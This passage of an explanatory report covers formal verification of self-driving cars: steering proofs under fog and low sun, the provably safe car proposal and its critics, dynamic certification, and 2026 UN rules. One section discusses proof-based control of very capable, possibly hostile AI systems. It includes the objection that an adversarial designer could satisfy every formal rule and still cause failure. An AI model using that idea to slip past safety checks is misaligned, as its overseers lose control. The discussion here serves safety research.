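Watson and colleagues make a separate table of mistakes for each condition and combine the results. For each stretch of taxiing, they calculate the probability of a violation and the states in which the aircraft is likely to end up. If the probability is 1 per cent in a bright stretch, and 5 per cent in the following dark stretch for an aircraft that completed the first without a violation, the total is 1 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 99, or 5.95 per cent. They also prove an upper limit on the probability that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches,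 so the light does not have to be predicted. The result covers only conditions that someone has listed and supplied pictures for, so it does not cover snow if snow was left out.

Another reply is to use the system only in conditions where the evidence is good. Mitra and colleagues describe how engineers can find such conditions with a perception contract, which specifies how wrong the estimate may be in each state. The engineers start with a wide range of conditions and check whether the contract is strict enough to keep the aircraft safe and whether the recorded estimates satisfy it. If either check fails, they narrow the range and try again. Researchers have used this method to find suitable light levels and sun angles for automated landing. The first check can be a proof, but the second still depends on the recordings.

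### Steering between two pictures

A study published in September 2026 tries to cover conditions between the recorded ones. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked with small networks that turn a camera picture directly into a steering angle for a car. In the driving simulator CARLA, they took two pictures from exactly the same point, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

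blend = clear picture + s × (degraded picture − clear picture), with s from 0 to 1

Because the only unknown is s, rather than thousands of separate pixels, a verification tool can calculate limits on the steering angle for all the blends at once. The team divided the range of s into 16 pieces to keep the limits tight.

They also needed to know how much steering error the car can tolerate. It drives at a constant speed v of 8.94 m/s and has 0.668 m of room on each side of its lane. If the wheels are off by a small angle δ (in radians) for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about v²T²δ/2L, where L = 3.005 m is the distance between its axles. With T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car the full 0.668 m. The tool certifies a network if its steering deviation, averaged over the whole lap, stays within this tolerance, even when the fog's strength varies from point to point. One of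 the two roads had 133 such points. Trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, whereas the calculation took minutes.

On each road, the team tested one network trained only in clear conditions and one trained in all conditions. This gave 12 combinations of road, network and degraded condition. The tool certified five, and in test drives the car kept to its lane in all five. The tool did not certify the other seven, and the car left its lane in five of them. In the remaining two, the car drove well in uniform fog and at night, but the tool found patterns of changing strength that would push the average past the tolerance.

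This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues chose T from the drives on one road, a highway. Only the other road, a city street, was a new test. There the tool certified just one case, low sun, in which the car strayed as far as it was allowed to.

The network trained only in clear conditions deviated more on average at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In fog on the city street, its average deviation was 69 per cent of the tolerance at full strength and 101 per cent at 41 per cent strength. In low sun, it was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at 60 per cent strength. The network would have passed a check that used only the full-strength pictures in both conditions. The car left its lane in both, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. But the test drives used full strength, at which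 the average deviation was within the tolerance, so something else must have contributed. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

A blend also differs from thinner fog, because it fades the whole picture towards the foggy one by the same proportion, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The team first tried a physical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's pictures fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They left out rain because it changes at random from picture to picture.

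The proof covers pictures from fixed points along the lap and does not cover a car that has already drifted to one side. It also concerns only the average deviation. A car that steers too far left on the first half of a lap and too far right on the second could have an average deviation near zero and still leave its lane twice.

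## The proposal for provably safe self-driving cars, and the objections to it

The proofs described so far each cover one part of a vehicle, such as its cruise controller or steering. A proposal from 2024 would combine several kinds of proof into a guarantee for a whole car. The proposal is a response to critics who say that formal verification is of little use for machines that move among people in the physical world. It would guarantee only that the car does not cause a collision as long as a list of assumptions holds.

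### The layers of a provable car

The lowest layer is the kernel, the core program that decides what every other program on the car's computer may do. For some small kernels, researchers have proved that certain faults cannot happen and that every operation finishes within a known time. The time limit matters because the 102.75 m following distance in the earlier example assumes a response within 1 s, and it is too short if the computer sometimes takes 2 s.

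The next layer is the sensors. Nobody can prove that a camera will recognise every pedestrian, so the proposal relies on ordinary reliability engineering, with measured failure rates, spare sensors and built-in error checks. This gives a probability that the car will miss another road user.

The top layer is a set of driving rules, and the proposal uses RSS for these. A neural network may do the driving, while a formally verified monitor blocks any command that would break the rules. Another option is to train a simpler program to imitate the network and then verify that program.

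One can limit how often the whole car causes a collision by adding up the probabilities that the assumptions fail. Suppose the sensors miss a vehicle in one hour out of a million, and the brakes are weaker than assumed equally often. If nothing else can go wrong, the car causes a collision in at most two hours out of a million. This limit holds even if the two failures tend to happen together. But the sum doesn't include the failure of any assumption that nobody wrote down.

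Spare sensors help less than one might expect, because the same conditions can blind them all. If two sensors each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same vehicle only once in a million encounters. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in fog thick enough to blind both, they both miss the vehicle at least 100 times as often.

### Causing a collision and being in one

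The proposal originally claimed that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Critics pointed out that a road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or that a pedestrian may run out. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump in front of the car and illegal acts by others.

RSS requires a car to be able to respond and brake without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian, but it also assumes limits on how pedestrians move. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans at 10 m/s, responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so that it needs 15 m to stop. If a child steps out 10 m ahead, the car hits her at about 7 m/s. To stop in time, it would have had to drive at no more than 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). If she stepped out 2 m ahead, the limit would be 2.6 m/s, a jogging pace.

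Somebody therefore has to decide how a car should expect a child behind a van to behave, and the proof takes that decision as given. Critics add that it can be hard to say who caused a crash, for example when a car slides on ice that the city should have cleared. They also suspect that manufacturers want such definitions partly to avoid liability.

The author replies that human drivers cannot stop for everyone who jumps out either, and that a machine required to prevent all harm would have to control everyone around it. This is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of blame, but passengers and pedestrians also care how many people get hurt. A car that often brakes for objects that are not there could be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being at fault under RSS.

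### Proofs for artificial intelligence in general

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can only control very capable AI systems by requiring proofs that the systems obey stated rules, and by building hardware that won't run anything without such a proof. Their examples include drones and machines that synthesise DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. They also accept a proved limit on the probability of harm.

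Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that the link between the symbols and the world remains unproved. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain software faults but could not show that the lander would survive the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

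The critics also doubt that anyone can model the most serious dangers. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation also needs initial measurements. Google researchers' 2024 map of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain in the same detail would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

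Some properties are hard even to state. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead people, so a formula for "never misinforms" would have to account for who sees the picture and what they already believe.

A valid proof about a DNA machine also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Somebody would have to inspect its circuits to check, which a user can't do for a chatbot on a distant server.

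### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems with verification in mind, rather than having to verify whatever system they already have. Suppose a car's route planner uses a search that may take any amount of time. The designer can stop the search after a tenth of a second and switch to a stored fallback route. The designer can then prove that the planner meets this time limit, even though the search itself is still unpredictable.

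He also denies that proving something about the future requires simulating it, and the invariant for the braking car supports this. Critics doubt that anyone will find such a convenient invariant for a large neural network, let alone for a human body.

For the DNA machine, the defenders propose a simpler property. The machine would synthesise only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority, and it would erase its secret keys if somebody tampered with it. A proof would then have to cover these safeguards, but not the biological effects of the sequences. This answers the objection about simulating human bodies, but the guarantee is much weaker because the authority could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

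Omohundro compares the approach with bridge building. Engineers follow design rules and tables of material strengths, and most of their bridges stand for decades. If they wrote the rules in a formal language, anyone could check that a design follows them without trusting the designer. One critic answers that the rules work because bridge engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that did so while following every rule. This objection matters most for the powerful and possibly hostile AI systems that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, and less for a cruise controller.

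### How much of the road fits in a model

The two sides disagree less about cars than about viruses. The critics expect formal verification to keep making cars safer, and the car proposal's author does not claim to have solved AI safety in general. They still disagree about how much of ordinary traffic a model can include.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, points out that a car has to predict the behaviour of toddlers, dogs, kangaroos and people on kinds of vehicle that did not exist when engineers designed it. It has to recognise when something is unfamiliar so that it can be cautious at the right moments. Its ability to do so depends on the features its network has learned, and nothing guarantees that these features separate the unfamiliar from the familiar. He concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world, and suggests speaking of provable safety "modulo assumptions",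 meaning safety as long as the assumptions hold. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they reduce the assumptions. The proposal's author adopted the phrase.

Another objection is that the program that blocks forbidden commands will either restrict the car so much that it cannot drive well or allow actions that nobody can prove safe. The author thinks most of the rules are simple enough, since they mainly limit speed and distance. The highway simulations support this for a single lane, where the monitor prevented every crash in the test. However, the proof assumed that the car knew the distances and speeds, and no model covers every image that a car relying on cameras might receive. On present evidence, the proposal could work for following another car on a motorway but not for driving on a school street.

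### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A conditional guarantee is more useful if the car can detect when the condition no longer holds. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the views of a working group of the engineering association IEEE in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They write that a monitor can detect that the brakes are too weak but cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less dangerous conditions, so engineers have to design and verify that response separately.

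Leahy and colleagues add that existing monitors are not designed to detect when the model itself has stopped matching the car or its surroundings. This seems slightly too strong, because the monitor that compares a car's speed with the predicted speed does detect one kind of mismatch. But this monitor can compare only quantities in the model. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the measured speed still agrees with the prediction, so the monitor does not intervene.

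They suggest that a system should keep a record of its own verification, so that it can work out which results a change has weakened and warn its users. In a more ambitious design, the system would also rerun simulations and tests on itself, although engineers would then have to verify the part that reruns them.

### What a proof saves in testing

Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring a car to have less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the rule given earlier for random tests, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million hours without an accident. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would need more than eight years, during which they would be on the road unverified, and a major software update could mean starting again.

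A proof replaces this test with tests of the proof's assumptions, which saves work only where the assumptions are easier to check than the accident rate. A team can measure a car's braking on wet and dry tracks in days, and the proof then covers every combination of speed and distance in the model. Other assumptions may take as much work to check as the accident rate. For example, the team again needs millions of hours of driving to show that the sensors miss a vehicle less than once in a million hours.

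Omohundro's main argument against relying on tests is that they estimate how often a system fails in typical use, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail. This is true, and a proof covers every input in its model. But an attacker can also target the proof's assumptions, for example by altering a stop sign so that the camera no longer recognises it. The car proposal leaves such cases to criminal law, since nobody blames a human driver when a vandal has removed the sign.

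### Safety after release

Dietterich also objects to the idea that engineers can establish safety once. He draws on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which describes safety as something an organisation has to maintain against disturbances. After release, people have to watch for anomalies and near misses, find their causes and change the design. Leveson found that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk, and Dietterich thinks budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover are often the biggest threat. A proof about a car does not cover such changes in the organisation that monitors it. The Waymo school bus violations began after a software update, and one later case depended on a remote assistant's wrong answer.

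*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form of approval that takes this into account. A certificate would list which uses are permitted in which contexts, such as delivering parcels by drone in a suburb. Designers and regulators would revise the list as they learn more, much as the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses and extends the approval later.

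Testing would have three stages. The first takes place in the laboratory and on formal models, while changes are still easy to make. In the second, engineers put the system into real surroundings under close control and look for situations in which it fails. In the third, the system works under supervision within its permitted contexts, which also shows whether users expected something different from it. A system can go back to an earlier stage at any time.

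In their example, a delivery drone has to land at once if it loses its wireless connection, and it must not land on a delivery robot below. Some probabilities in the model remain symbols until somebody measures them. Suppose a flight crosses 20 stretches of street, the drone loses its connection on each with probability p, and the robot is underneath with a probability of 2 per cent. The probability of hitting the robot is then

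0.02 × (1 − (1 − p)²⁰)

With p = 0.1 per cent in a suburb, the result is about 0.04 per cent per flight. In a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, p might be 1 per cent, which gives 0.36 per cent per flight. If the regulator accepts at most 0.1 per cent per flight, p can be no higher than about 0.26 per cent, so the certificate would cover the suburb but not the city. If new buildings raised p in the suburb to 0.3 per cent, permission to fly there would have to end. The designers could change the drone, for instance by making it land on roofs, and apply for the city again.

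This works well for a lost connection, which the drone can record, but less well for a hazard missing from the model. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that formal methods cannot make an autonomous system completely safe and do not establish how much risk is acceptable.

### What regulators accept as evidence in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical texts. Countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. An official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect only about a month after the vote.

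The draft UN rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case for an authority to review, according to Inside Global Tech's account, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a document of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and the rules centre on it rather than on a fixed driving test. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A car that is never to blame for a collision but collides more often than such a driver could therefore satisfy RSS and fail the UN rules.

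WAM reports that manufacturers must provide results from simulation, track tests and real-world trials as evidence. They also need an audited safety management system, and they must monitor the vehicles' performance after release and report on it. This is close to what Leveson and Dietterich recommend. A proposed amendment of June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool they use.

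Formal proof does not appear in GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed regulation, which names only virtual, track and real-world testing as means of validation. But a safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, so a manufacturer could presumably include a proof as support for one of its claims. For the car that keeps its distance, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
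|---|---|
| The car does not hit the car ahead if the claims below are true | Proof |
| Its brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Track tests |
| Its software responds within 1 s | Proof about the kernel, timing tests |
| Cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Recordings of traffic |
| Its sensors report distance and speed accurately enough | Simulation, track tests and road trials |

The proof would show the authority which claims the tests have to support. It would not replace the tests, and a reviewer would need enough expertise to check that the model in the proof describes the car.

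European Union rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. They supplement performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the US regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN draft and on how it could relate to future American rules.

Officials are still working out what counts as good evidence under the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft guide to the requirements that includes advice on evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper of 2 October 2026 still lists the generation of evidence among the points needing further consideration. The working group is due to discuss the safety case provisions in The Hague in December.
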